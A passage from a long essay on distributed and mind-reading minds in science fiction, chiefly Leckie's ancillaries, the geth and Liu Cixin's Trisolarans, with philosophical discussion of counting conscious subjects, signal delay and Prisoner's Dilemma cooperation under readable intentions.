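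The Tines eventually obtain radio, and Tyrathect is the first to think with it. Matthews quotes the passage in which her members stand so far apart that her pack is almost as wide as a castle, and she feels she sees as a god would. She wonders whether only her own personality can cope with thought at radio speed. Flenser's personality reasserts itself almost at once and begins to plan an empire.

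### A warship with human bodies

In Leckie's *Ancillary Justice*, the *Justice of Toren* is a troop carrier of the Radch, an empire that conquers planets and turns some of its captives into *ancillaries*, human bodies controlled by its ships. The ship stations a unit of twenty ancillaries, called One Esk, in the occupied city of Ors under an officer named Awn. The empire's ruler orders Awn to have a group of civilians executed, and One Esk's bodies kill them. The ship is later destroyed, and only one ancillary survives. Under the name Breq, she seeks revenge on the ruler.

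Leckie told Liz Bourke in *Sleeps With Monsters* (2014) that surgeons make an ancillary by destroying the brain's sense of who it is, then rebuilding the damaged tissue so that the brain perceives itself as part of the ship. Reviews often describe ancillaries as mind-wiped prisoners, which she said is not accurate. Communications equipment maintains a constant signal between the ship and its bodies. Some bodies never adjust. Leckie gives no maximum range for the signal, and she cheerfully admits that much of the technology works because the story needs it to.

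The ship's unity is not quite complete even when the signal is working. *Economics of Poverty Between the Posthuman and the Other in Ancillary Sword* (2021) quotes Breq's recollection that each unit seemed to have "its own almost-identity", although every ancillary was also just hands, feet and a voice for the ship. Leckie, quoted in Strange Horizons, has likewise described her narrator as the ship, the twenty-body unit and a single body of that unit, and she narrates from all three positions.

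During the crisis in Ors, someone uses a device that cuts One Esk's bodies off from the ship and from each other, according to Books That Slay's *Ancillary Justice Summary, Characters and Themes*. Unlike Stapledon's lost birds, which become simple animals, each body can still see, reason and act, so part of one mind becomes twenty separate thinkers for a while.

Leckie told Bourke that the story would have gone differently if another ancillary had outlived the ship in Breq's place. Breq's body, One Esk Nineteen, was not the closest to the shuttle it needed to escape, so she believes the ship chose it deliberately. The ship would have had no reason to choose if its bodies were interchangeable. She also suggests that a ship may change over time as it acquires different bodies.

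### Programs that need company

The geth in BioWare's *Mass Effect* series (2007 onward) are software. The quarians, another species, built them as labourers and tried to shut them down when the geth started asking questions about themselves. A geth body, or *platform*, is a machine that houses many programs, which can move between platforms. The programs exchange data over a network and make decisions by consensus.

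Individual geth programs are not very intelligent. An ordinary platform on its own has little more than animal instincts, but geth become more intelligent as more of them gather nearby. In groups they can reason and plan as well as any other species in the games. Legion, a geth introduced in *Mass Effect 2* (2010), can travel alone because its platform houses 1,183 programs, where a normal one has about a hundred. It calls itself "we". The games give no exact limit on how far apart geth can be and still think together. Geth dislike separation so much that they are building an enormous structure to house all their programs at once.

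The geth disagree even though they are connected. One faction, which the others call heretics, leaves to serve a race of ancient machines. The heretics then prepare a virus that would convert the rest by introducing a tiny error into their basic arithmetic, changing every conclusion that depends on that arithmetic. Legion and the player must choose between destroying the heretics and using the virus to rewrite them instead. Legion's programs split almost evenly, and it leaves the decision to the player.

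The four cases differ mainly in how much thinking a part can do by itself. Stapledon's birds can do almost none, so cutting the link destroys the shared mind and leaves no comparable mind in its place. A lone geth platform or a broken Tine pack keeps some ability, while a lone ancillary keeps nearly all of it. The more capable the parts are, the more breaking the link resembles dividing one mind into several.

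### How delay divides a mind

Distance can make a signal too weak to use or too late to be useful. The limit on Stapledon's flocks must be signal strength, because radio crosses a mile in about five millionths of a second. Engineers can strengthen a weak signal with amplifiers and relays, but they cannot make any signal travel faster than light.

How late is too late depends on how quickly the parts have to act. Suppose that each body in a distributed mind must choose its next move every tenth of a second, as an animal in a fight might. To consult another body first, it has to send a message and get an answer within that time. If the signal travels at speed *v* and the time available is *t*, the greatest distance at which this works is

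*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

with the division by two because the message has to go there and back. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so a mind joined by sound could be 17 metres wide. Radio travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second, which gives 15,000 kilometres, slightly more than the diameter of the Earth. The table shows what happens at other distances if each body keeps making ten decisions a second and thinking takes no extra time.

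| Distance and signal | One-way delay | Time for a reply | Decisions made before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres, sound | 29 milliseconds | 59 milliseconds | None |
| 1 kilometre, sound | 2.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds | About 59 |
| 1 kilometre, radio | 3.3 microseconds | 6.7 microseconds | None |
| Earth to the Moon, radio | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | About 26 |
| Earth to Mars, radio or light | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes | About 3,600 to 27,000 |

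A Tine pack ten metres across could therefore work if its members could hear each other at that distance. Sound would take about 30 milliseconds to cross the pack, which is close to the time slower signals take to cross a human brain. A pack spread across a kilometre would be far too slow to fight. Radio solves this problem because it crosses a kilometre in the time sound takes to travel about a millimetre.

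A body on Mars, by contrast, would have to make thousands of decisions before it could learn what a body on Earth thought of the first one. Acting without consultation does not by itself create a second mind. A person's spinal cord pulls a hand away from a flame before the brain has registered the pain, and nobody counts the spinal cord as another person. But a body that has to converse, negotiate or fight for half an hour without consultation cannot rely on reflexes. It needs its own judgment, plans and memories, which are most of what a separate mind has.

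The two bodies could send each other all their memories, but by the time the memories arrived, each would have had new experiences and acted on what it knew. Sharing might keep them similar, but they would never both have the same information at the same time. If they disagreed about something important, each could act on its own opinion before hearing the other's.

A mind that took a year over each thought could treat the signal delay to Mars as negligible. Even such slowness would not help much across the galaxy, which light takes about 100,000 years to cross. In a talk reported by Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, the spaceflight researcher Kelvin Long argued that the speed of light would severely limit any universe-wide mind. Stapledon's galactic mind avoids this problem only because its members communicate by telepathy.

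### A ruler at war with herself

Anaander Mianaai, who has ruled the Radch for three thousand years, lives in thousands of cloned bodies on many planets. She is Leckie's example of a mind that distance has helped to divide. In *Ancillary Sword*, Breq explains that each clone's brain grew around the implants that join it to the others, so none of them has ever experienced being anyone else. Mianaai should therefore be more unified than *Justice of Toren*, whose bodies all began as different people.

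In *Ancillary Justice*, Anaander Mianaai has many bodies, and her mind splits into opposing sides. SuperSummary's guide to the novel traces the division to her destruction of a planetary system centuries before the main events. Some of her bodies later favour reform, including a treaty with the powerful alien Presger. Others oppose it, and the two sides secretly work against each other. Liptak's *Ancillary Interview* describes them as factions fighting for control.

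An ordinary person can also be torn over a terrible act, so distance did not cause this quarrel. But an ordinary person has one body and eventually has to choose. Mianaai can pursue opposite policies in different places for centuries, and a body that wants to keep a secret has plenty of time before the others can check on it. Her ability to hide things from herself is one of the problems of sharing information over large distances. Leckie told Deeds in a 2015 interview that much of her preparation went into the problems and advantages of such sharing.

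The ship begins to divide in a similar way while all its bodies are still connected. One of Mianaai's factions secretly alters the ship's programming, and a segment recites a false account of the killings in Ors. SuperSummary notes that Breq later traces her sense of being separate from the ship to her surprise at hearing this account. People are not normally surprised to hear themselves say what they believe. Connecting the bodies evidently does not guarantee a single mind if someone controls what passes between them.

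Near the end of the novel, Breq tells several of Mianaai's bodies, face to face, that they are at war with each other. The ruler can no longer pretend not to know, and open fighting begins.

### An argument that some minds cannot be counted

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson think that questions such as exactly when Mianaai stopped being one person may have no answer. In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (2023), they model what they call an *ancillary mind* on Leckie's ship. It consists of an orbiting computer, Aleph, and 200 humanoid robots on the planet below, in ten platoons of twenty.

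In some versions of this system, the minds are easy to count. If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only send it pictures and sound, there is one mind. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only passes on their messages, there are 200. If Aleph and the robots all think for themselves and exchange simple messages, there are 201. If the connections are so fast and rich that it hardly matters where any piece of thinking happens, there is one mind spread over 201 places.

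The interesting versions are in between. Suppose one platoon looks at a field of flowers. Sixteen robots judge that half of the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. Aleph might adopt the majority's answer or take a weighted average, which is 54 per cent. It sends its answer back, and the four dissenters might accept it or settle on a compromise such as 60 per cent. Each robot could also choose between its own plan and Aleph's by following the stronger one. If its plan to pick one flower has a strength of 3.4, and Aleph's plan to pick another has a strength of 2.6, the robot follows its own.

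The robots are then more independent than hands but less independent than soldiers. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that some systems of this kind are neither clearly one subject nor clearly many, a *subject* being a centre of experience. Their argument has five steps:

1. Computers could in principle be conscious, and what matters for consciousness is how a system processes information.
2. The number of minds in a system depends on how its parts are connected, and connection comes in degrees.
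3. Someone could turn 201 separate minds into one by making many tiny changes to the connections.
4. No single tiny change would take the system from definitely 201 minds to definitely one.
5. So at some stages the system has no definite number of minds.

This is a version of an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough of them leaves no heap. Schwitzgebel and Nelson set aside gaps in space that signals cross without meaningful delay. But gradually lengthening the delay would produce the kind of series they need. If Aleph moved slowly from low orbit to the distance of Mars, the robots would have to rely more and more on themselves, and no single kilometre would mark the point at which they became separate minds.

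Their conclusion about self-knowledge follows from defining *introspection* as a process by which someone comes to represent their own mind. Finding out what another mind contains requires communication or something like it. Suppose that Aleph expects a robot called A3 to have settled on 60 per cent blue and sends a query to check. The query is introspection if Aleph and A3 are one mind, and communication if they are two. If there is no fact about whether they are one or two, there is also no fact about which process the query is.

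One reader of Schwitzgebel's blog doubted the introspection half of this. Even if Aleph and A3 belong to a single mind, Aleph's knowledge that A3 sees 60 per cent looks rather like a person's knowledge of a neighbour's opinion, especially if Aleph thinks the answer is 50. The reader also offered a partial reply. People who know about an optical illusion can notice by introspection that two lines look unequal to them, even while believing the lines are equal. So disagreement between the parts does not rule out introspection, though it may still matter whether Aleph represents A3's judgment as its own.

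The number of minds also matters morally. If someone destroys the system, it is unclear how many people have died. If A3 makes a promise, either A3 or the whole system might have to keep it. If A3 jumps into a volcano on Aleph's instructions, the jump could be a suicide under orders or something more like sacrificing a limb.

### The case for whole numbers

Many people will feel that the number of subjects must be definite, whether or not anyone can discover it. One way to defend this is to count bodies, which gives 201. Schwitzgebel and Nelson set that answer aside because they are interested in persons as thinking beings. Counting bodies would also make Mianaai thousands of people from the start, however well her implants worked.

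Another defence appeals to sudden changes in nature. Water cools gradually and then freezes, and a beam bends under a growing load until it snaps. A distributed mind might similarly unify or split all at once. Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that some systems might behave like this, but see no reason why every possible system should, or why the sudden change should always come at the boundary between one mind and many. Their reply is convincing because the defence fails if even one possible system changes gradually from one mind to many.

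The most serious rival is *discrete phenomenal realism*, the view that there are real facts about what it is like to be something and that these facts are always definite. Either there is something it is like to be A3 or there is not. The number of subjects could then jump from 201 to one even though the system's workings had barely changed.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that this would separate consciousness from everything a psychologist could observe. Systems on either side of the jump would behave in almost the same way and give almost the same answers about themselves. None of the robots would notice that it had just become a separate person. This is a serious objection, but someone who already believes that facts about experience go beyond facts about information processing might be willing to accept the separation.

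### Minds that mostly overlap

*Mostly Overlapping Minds* (Schwitzgebel 2023) describes a harder case, suggested by Nelson, in which two robots share a box that hovers between them and does most of their thinking. The box is as closely connected to each robot as the parts of an ordinary brain are to each other. Each robot also has one experience that depends on its own circuits and that the other lacks.

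Someone who insists on a whole number of minds could call the arrangement impossible, but it is hard to see why it would be. They could say that two minds literally share the experiences in the box, but this conflicts with the usual assumption that if one experience occurs together with a second, and the second with a third, then the first and third also occur together. Or they could say that each robot has its own copy of every experience in the box. The box would then produce each experience twice, although it would produce it only once if connected to one robot.

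Counting the minds becomes harder if some experiences can be switched off. Suppose that 200 robots each have 999,999 experiences from a shared box and one of their own, such as a barely noticeable shape at the edge of vision. A prankster can turn the private experiences off and on. If turning them off merges the robots into one mind, the prankster can repeatedly reduce 200 minds to one and bring them back while changing almost nothing that anyone experiences. If the robots stay separate, there are 200 minds with exactly the same experiences from the same machinery.

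A commenter on the blog was prepared to accept the sudden merger. That position is consistent, and the example does not refute it. But the example does show that, if the commenter is right, we would learn little from knowing the number of minds, because the difference between one person and 200, which ought to matter enormously, would depend on a few faint shapes.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) generalize the argument in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*. They now define a conscious subject narrowly, as a bundle of experiences that all occur together and belong to no larger bundle. They imagine two aliens who have a million experiences each but share only one, the faint sound of a distant motor. These seem to be two subjects. A system in which a million experiences are shared and only two are not, a green dot and a red dot, seems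 to be one subject with a slight split. If the aliens' brains slowly fuse, the first arrangement becomes the second, and somewhere in the middle neither "one" nor "two" is a good answer.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson respond to the possible objection that nobody can imagine being an indefinite number of subjects. They argue that the demand to imagine this contradicts itself, because imagining what such a system feels would bring together in one imagination experiences that are not fully together in the system. Humans cannot imagine a bat's experience of echolocation either, even though bats have it.

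Schwitzgebel and Nelson mention a harder objection in a footnote. Some philosophers believe that nothing at the most basic level of reality is vague, and that the unity of experience is part of that level. Anyone who accepts both claims has to deny that unity can be vague. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who partly inspired their view, would have denied that unity is basic. They also point out that the objection does not rule out an exact fractional number of subjects, although it is far from obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than 0.7.

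The dispute therefore depends mostly on the second premise, that connections settle how many minds there are. Most scientific theories of consciousness fit this premise. One theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and "widely" is a matter of degree. Integrated information theory is an exception. It measures how unified a system is, and its mathematics always produces a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think this counts against the theory, because a tiny difference in structure could then change the number of subjects by any amount.

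Today's AI instances also raise the counting problem, since they share weights but not contexts. The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan may be a human example. They were born with partly joined brains, and each can report some of what the other senses, though they have different personalities. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think the right answer might be somewhere between one and two, although most people would say two without hesitation. They also think that when one twin reports what the other is sensing, she may be neither simply introspecting nor simply receiving a message.

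## The Trisolarans and other minds that cannot hide their thoughts

The Trisolarans in Liu Cixin's trilogy read each other's thoughts through the air, without the shared brain tissue that links the Hogan twins. The trilogy consists of *The Three-Body Problem* (2008), *The Dark Forest* (2008) and *Death's End* (2010). The Trisolarans live four light years away, on a planet whose three suns move unpredictably and may one day swallow it. They send a fleet to conquer Earth, and the voyage will last about four centuries. They also send *sophons* ahead of the fleet. These are computers the size of a proton that can spy on whatever humans write or say aloud and report home instantly.

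### How the Trisolarans find out about lying

Liu explains Trisolaran minds through a conversation in the prologue to *The Dark Forest* (English translation, 2015). A sophon displays the aliens' messages as text on the retinas of Mike Evans, who leads a group of human collaborators. The aliens tell him that they understand the parts of the human documents he has given them but not the whole. They have traced the problem to the words "think" and "say", which they had taken for synonyms.

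Trisolarans communicate whenever they think. Their brains emit electromagnetic waves at all frequencies, including visible light, strongly enough for others to read at some distance. They have no other organs of communication, and they regard human speech as a makeshift substitute used by brains too weak to transmit thoughts directly.

Evans tests his guess about the Trisolarans by telling one of them a version of Little Red Riding Hood. A grandmother goes out and tells the children to open the door to nobody but her. A wolf eats her, puts on her clothes and asks the children to let it in. The Trisolaran cannot follow the story. It reasons that the children would have known the wolf wanted to eat them if the wolf communicated with them, so the wolf should have kept away. Evans sees that his listener has no concept of hidden thoughts. After some thought, the Trisolaran sees this too and writes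 "I am afraid of you," and Evans never hears from the aliens again.

A later conversation in the same novel qualifies their honesty. In the excerpt that Macmillan published, a Trisolaran tells another collaborator that its people can communicate without displaying their thoughts, especially now that they have advanced technology, but that openness has become a custom. They also practice a simple form of deceit. Armies disguise themselves, but an enemy who becomes suspicious and asks will usually get the truth. *Kígyó és hazugság* ("Snake and Lie"; Beke and Simonyi, 2023) ties Trisolaran truthfulness to the biology of Trisolaran thinking. That fits the prologue, but "custom" and "usually" imply more choice than biology would allow. Liu never fully reconciles the disguised armies with the Trisolarans' need to ask what pretending is.

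As their wars show, the Trisolarans are not a hive. A Trisolaran who reads a neighbour's thought knows that it belongs to the neighbour.

### The Wallfacers

Sophons cannot read human thoughts, so a plan is safe only inside somebody's head. The United Nations chooses four people, gives them almost unlimited resources, and asks each to devise a defence without telling anyone what it is. It calls them Wallfacers, after an old Eastern name for meditators. They may lie to everyone, and officials must carry out their orders without explanation. The Trisolarans, who struggle to understand even simple schemes, recruit human "Wallbreakers" to work out what each Wallfacer is really doing.

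One drawback is that nobody can believe a Wallfacer who tells the truth. Luo Ji, an unambitious sociologist, does not know why the UN chose him and refuses the job. As Whitman Cobb (2021) recounts in *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice*, he spends his Wallfacer funding on a luxurious house and tells officials that this is not part of a strategy. They don't believe him. Eventually they put his wife and child into hibernation to force him to work. A telepath could have confirmed that he was telling the truth, but would also have learned that one of Earth's four secret strategies did not exist.

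Luo Ji eventually threatens to broadcast the position of Trisolaris to the rest of the galaxy, which would lead another civilisation to destroy it, although the broadcast would also reveal Earth's position. He prepares the broadcast under cover of a project to track the alien fleet. The Trisolarans turn back, and LitCharts' *The Dark Forest* quotes their admission: "In the end, strategy was where we failed."

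The plot of Liu Cixin's trilogy links secrecy, at most, to skill in outwitting opponents, which is a small part of intelligence. Some critics find a more general theory of intelligence in the books. *The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence* suggests that human intellect may lie in the gap between thought and communication, where people decide what to disclose. Wang, in *Liu Cixin's Three Body Trilogy*, observes that the books prize private inner life "to an almost sinister extent". But the Trisolarans, who have almost no gap between thought and communication, built the sophons. Wu Zhongliang (2024), in a Chinese article on what Trisolaran civilisation suggests about the progress of science, argues that their openness and their advanced technology are connected.

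### What the Trisolarans learn

In *The Dark Forest*, a Trisolaran says its people are as good at deceit as a human five-year-old. They become much better at it in *Death's End*. Luo Ji's threat keeps the peace for about sixty years, during which Trisolaris shares science and humanity shares art. The Trisolarans send an android called Sophon, who receives visitors with a tea ceremony. She encourages Cheng Xin, a kind and popular engineer, to succeed Luo Ji as Swordholder, the one person who can trigger the broadcast.

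Trisolaris promises that none of its nearly indestructible probes remain in the Solar System. Moments after Cheng Xin takes over, six of the probes head for Earth at full speed. According to SuperSummary's guide to *Death's End*, Sophon later explains that Trisolaris had hoped Cheng Xin would be elected and had planned to attack as soon as she took over.

So "unable to lie" does not describe the Trisolarans throughout the trilogy. Their biology need not have changed, because open thoughts only prevent lies to someone close enough to read them. Humans know the Trisolarans through text and through Sophon, their only physical presence on Earth according to SuperSummary. Even in the first novel, sophons ruin physics by tampering with experimental results, which misleads scientists without anyone telling them anything.

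The Netflix series *3 Body Problem* (2024) renames the aliens the San-Ti and has them speak aloud to Evans. It also makes their discovery of lying a public event. Domus' *In 3 Body Problem, humans' secret weapon is fiction* describes how the aliens put "You are bugs" on every screen on Earth after learning that humans cannot be trusted. In the first novel, a group of scientists sees the message for two seconds.

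Domus adds that the phrase puzzles fans, who ask whether beings that cannot lie can use metaphors or leave things out. They can do both. A metaphor deceives nobody if the audience recognizes it, and in *The Dark Forest* a Trisolaran compares humans to snakes. The same Trisolaran declines to explain why an order matters, and the delighted collaborator congratulates it on learning to conceal.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

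People who call the Trisolarans "honest aliens" may mean that others can read their thoughts, that they cannot lie, that they have no concept of lying, or that they cannot tell when someone lies to them. Liu's prologue presents all four traits together, but other writers have imagined them separately.

The Houyhnhnms, the rational horses of Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), have no word for lying and call it saying "the thing which was not". They cannot read minds, but they can suspect a lie and keep a secret. Gulliver's master thinks lying is absurd because it defeats the purpose of speech, which is to pass on facts. Yet when Gulliver truthfully says that he came over the sea in a wooden vessel, the master replies that he must be mistaken or saying the thing which was not, because he is sure that there is no land beyond the sea. Later, Gulliver begs him not to reveal that his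 clothes are not part of his body, and the master keeps the secret until the clothes wear out.

The Ariekei of China Miéville's *Embassytown* (2011) cannot lie, but they know what a lie is. Each speaks with two mouths at once, in a language so closely bound to thought that a speaker cannot state what it does not believe. They find lying thrilling and hold festivals at which human ambassadors say plainly false things about objects. Some Ariekei compete to tell lies themselves and mostly fail. They also cannot easily describe anything that has not happened, so they ask humans to act out strange scenes that they can then use as similes. At the end of the book, the narrator teaches a group of them to go from "this is like that" to "this is that". The metaphor is literally false, and once they can say it, they can also lie. Nobody in the book reads an Ariekes's thoughts, and an Ariekes can hide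 something by staying silent.

In Hoyle's *The Black Cloud*, the thoughts of an intelligent gas cloud are open only to its own parts, which exchange them by radio. One character therefore expects any individuals among the parts to have merged. The Cloud cannot see human thoughts this way. When governments on Earth fire nuclear missiles at it, it learns of the attack from the scientists.

| | Can others read their thoughts? | Can they lie? | Do they know what lying is? | Can they detect lies? |
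|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trisolarans, at first | Yes, other Trisolarans nearby | Hardly, face to face | No, until Evans explains it | Not human ones |
| Houyhnhnms | No | Nothing prevents it, but they don't | Barely | Poorly |
| Ariekei, at first | No | No | Yes, and they enjoy it | Yes, when the facts are in plain view |
| The Black Cloud | Only its own parts | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Readable thoughts make lying pointless only when the listener can read them. How easily a mind is fooled depends mostly on its experience. The Trisolarans are easy to fool because they have never had to doubt anyone, while Silverberg's David Selig, a telepath who grew up among liars, is very hard to fool. The linked people of *Pluribus* cannot lie, but they can still mislead.

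### Do open thoughts lead to trust?

In E. E. "Doc" Smith's *The Galaxy Primes* (1965), powerful telepaths open the minds of some twenty men on a corrupt planet, and one of the telepaths insists that the men will "go forward instead of backward". Matthews sees little reason to expect this and points out that social media also gave people more access to each other, with as many bad results as good. Smith's telepaths can force their way past the mental screens of anyone weaker, so the openness he imagines is unequal.

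The hope is a common one, and the reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

1. People with open thoughts cannot deceive anyone who reads them.
2. Anyone who reads them therefore knows what they will do.
3. Anyone who knows what they will do can trust them.

The first step is nearly true by definition, but it requires a reader who is close enough and paying attention. A disguised Trisolaran soldier goes undetected until an enemy thinks to ask. The reader also learns only what the other person believes, and a sincere belief can be false. Bill Hines, one of the Wallfacers, develops a machine that implants beliefs, and an early test leaves its subject convinced that water is poisonous.

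The second step is mistaken because knowing a person's present thoughts is not the same as knowing their future actions. People change their minds and meet situations they have never considered. Even the most thorough reading of Luo Ji's mind on the day the UN chose him would have found no trace of the plan that later stopped the invasion.

The third step fails most clearly. To trust someone can mean relying on what they say or relying on them to treat you well. The Trisolaran in *The Dark Forest* asks its human collaborators to help wipe out humanity, and adds that it will then wipe them out too. It is entirely reliable in the first sense but not the second. Immanuel Kant saw this problem in his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), which imagines rational beings on another planet who can only think aloud. He wrote that unless they were as pure as angels, it is hard to see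 how they could live together in peace or have any respect for one another. Kant may be too gloomy, since beings who had always heard each other's passing spite might learn to ignore it. But Liu's Trisolarans, with their wars, are closer to Kant's prediction than to Smith's.

Openness does help people tell friends from enemies. Whether that produces trust depends on how many friends there are.

### A dissenter with open thoughts

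The best-known good deed by a Trisolaran is a dissident's treasonous warning to Earth. After the Chinese astrophysicist Ye Wenjie broadcasts a greeting into space, the dissident replies that she must not answer, but she does. Quillette's *China, the West, and the Three Body Problem* (2024) explains that an answer would let the Trisolarans locate Earth and invade.

It is not obvious how a pacifist could survive in the listening service of a militaristic state where everyone's thoughts are visible. Liu published the scene before he described Trisolaran thought in the second novel, so he may not have considered the problem, but the first novel allows an explanation. The listener works alone at a remote station, so nobody is nearby to read his decision to send the warning, which he makes only after Earth's message arrives. By the time his ruler questions him and he admits to everything, the warning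 is already on its way.

A dissenter in such a society could therefore act alone or on impulse, but it could hardly join a conspiracy, because conspirators have to meet, wait and behave normally in the meantime. If openness is partly a custom, the dissenter could also refuse to display its thoughts, though the refusal would look suspicious.

All this assumes that dissenters are rare. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that unpopular regimes can last because people hide their real opinions, so each opponent feels alone. Such a regime would be in trouble on Trisolaris, where opponents would recognise each other on sight and know their numbers. Although open thoughts should weaken a lone rebel, they should help opponents who form a majority.

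Zhang (2024) notes in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival* that Trisolaris is a totalitarian society and that Liu attributes this to the constant threat of destruction. By Kuran's reasoning, either most Trisolarans must sincerely accept the regime, or its officials must be able to read the population's thoughts while hiding their own. The first seems more likely in the novels, because few Trisolarans doubt that their planet is in danger.

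### A worked example with two players

The value of reading minds depends on what the readers do with the knowledge. A standard way to study this is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a single round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Neither Ada nor Ben can see what the other will do. If Ben cooperates, Ada gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her either way, and the same is true for Ben, so they both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

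**Both players are readable.** Each can now see how the other intends to decide before either acts. This matters only if at least one player's decision depends on what they see. If both have already resolved to defect, they still get 1 point each. The table gives the points a player earns with each of three policies: always defect, always cooperate, and *match*, which means cooperating only with someone who will cooperate in return.

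| Player's policy | Against "always defect" | Against "always cooperate" | Against "match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Match | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If Ben matches, Ada gets 3 by matching and only 1 by always defecting, so neither has a reason to switch away from matching. But if Ben always defects, Ada can do no better than defect too. Mutual reading makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. If Ada always cooperates and Ben can see that, he can defect and take 5, so mutual reading doesn't help her.

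If each matcher waits to see whether the other will cooperate, they could wait forever. One solution is to cooperate with anyone who has the same policy, which a player can check without predicting what the other will do. *Program Equilibrium* (2004), by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, used this idea to show how programs that read each other's code could cooperate in a game played only once.

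Suppose Ben can read Ada's mind but she cannot read his. Defecting gets him 5 points instead of 3 if he sees that she will cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if he sees that she will defect. So he defects either way, and Ada, who can work this out, defects too. They get 1 point each, as they did when neither was readable. Ben could promise to match her choice, and Ada would cooperate if she believed him. But she cannot check the promise, and he would gain 2 points by breaking it.

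When only Ben can read the other's mind, he can therefore reward Ada's cooperation but has no reason to. Both would be better off if Ada could read his mind too.

### Gauthier's half-readable people

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this result. *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares *straightforward maximisers*, who always do whatever benefits them most at the moment, with *constrained maximisers*, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return. If everyone were perfectly readable, constrained maximisers would do better, because others would cooperate only with them. Real people are not perfectly readable, so Gauthier supposes they are *translucent*, meaning others can judge their character better than by guessing but not with certainty.

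Whether constraint pays then depends on three numbers. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and gets exploited. With the payoffs above, the average scores are:

- constrained maximiser: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
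- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4*rq*

Everyone starts from the 1 point that mutual defection gives. A constrained maximiser gains 2 more from each successful cooperation and loses 1 from each exploitation, while a straightforward maximiser gains 4 from each successful exploitation. Constraint pays better when

*p*/*q* > 3/2 + 1/(2*r*)

Recognition has to be more than 2.5 times as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than 6.5 times as likely if only a tenth is. So cooperation is hard to start among strangers who are mostly selfish, and it gets easier as more people take part.

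There is some evidence that people cannot fully hide their intentions. *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, describes an experiment in which strangers talked for up to half an hour, then played a Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted each other's choices better than chance. Some groups were free to make promises, though, so the players may have relied on promises as well as faces.

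One of Gauthier's critics, the game theorist Ken Binmore, calls his argument the "transparent disposition fallacy". Binmore argues that if players can read each other's characters before they choose, they are playing a different game, and the original Prisoner's Dilemma still has only one rational answer. He is correct, but this weakens Gauthier's argument only if real encounters resemble the original game more than the new one, and people who deal with each other usually know something about each other's characters.

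Geoffrey Sayre-McCord pointed out that if people reward those who seem constrained, the person who profits most may be one who can fake constraint. Such pretence is much less of a problem for Trisolarans among themselves than for humans, who can practise their expressions. Another philosopher, Peter Danielson, noted that kindness is not necessarily rewarded when players can read each other. A player who matches other matchers but defects against anyone who always cooperates would earn 5 points instead of 3 in the middle column of the table.

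The deepest objection concerns what Ben should do if Ada has read him correctly and irrevocably cooperated, since he can now get 5 by defecting. Gauthier holds that if it was rational for Ben to become a constrained maximiser, it is also rational for him to act like one now. Derek Parfit and others reply that a person can benefit from a disposition to act irrationally, but that this does not make the act rational. For example, a reputation for wild revenge might benefit someone who never has a good reason to take revenge.

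Cheng Xin faces this problem when the probes are ten minutes from Earth. A Swordholder keeps the peace by being disposed to destroy both worlds if Trisolaris attacks. Once it has attacked, the broadcast can no longer prevent the attack and will probably doom everyone she is supposed to protect, and Cheng Xin throws the switch away. In a 1984 essay on nuclear deterrence, Gauthier defended carrying out threats like the Swordholder's if it was rational to make them.

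The Trisolarans expected Cheng Xin not to retaliate. They cannot read her thoughts, but they have studied her character. Zhang reports their estimates of how well each candidate would deter them: about 90 per cent for Luo Ji, 10 per cent for Cheng Xin and 100 per cent for the ruthless Thomas Wade. In Gauthier's terms, Cheng Xin is translucent, and they have judged her correctly. A disposition not to retaliate is admirable in many ways, but it is dangerous to show to an enemy who is looking for it.

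### The chain of suspicion

Luo Ji bases his threat on a theory about what happens when civilisations cannot read each other at all. He starts from two principles that Ye Wenjie gave him, that survival is the first need of any civilisation and that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays constant. He then adds what he calls the *chain of suspicion*. Civilisation A cannot tell whether B is benevolent. Even if B is, A cannot tell whether B thinks A is benevolent, and so on without end. In a line that Whitman Cobb quotes, neither can "know what you think about what I think about what you're thinking about me".

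The novel's argument also depends on the *technological explosion*. A weak civilisation might overtake a strong one in the time a message takes to travel between them, so waiting is never safe. Luo Ji concludes that the universe is a dark forest in which every civilisation is an armed hunter that hides and shoots whatever it finds.

The economist Thomas Schelling had described the same mechanism on a smaller scale in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An armed householder surprises an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because the other might shoot, or might expect him to.

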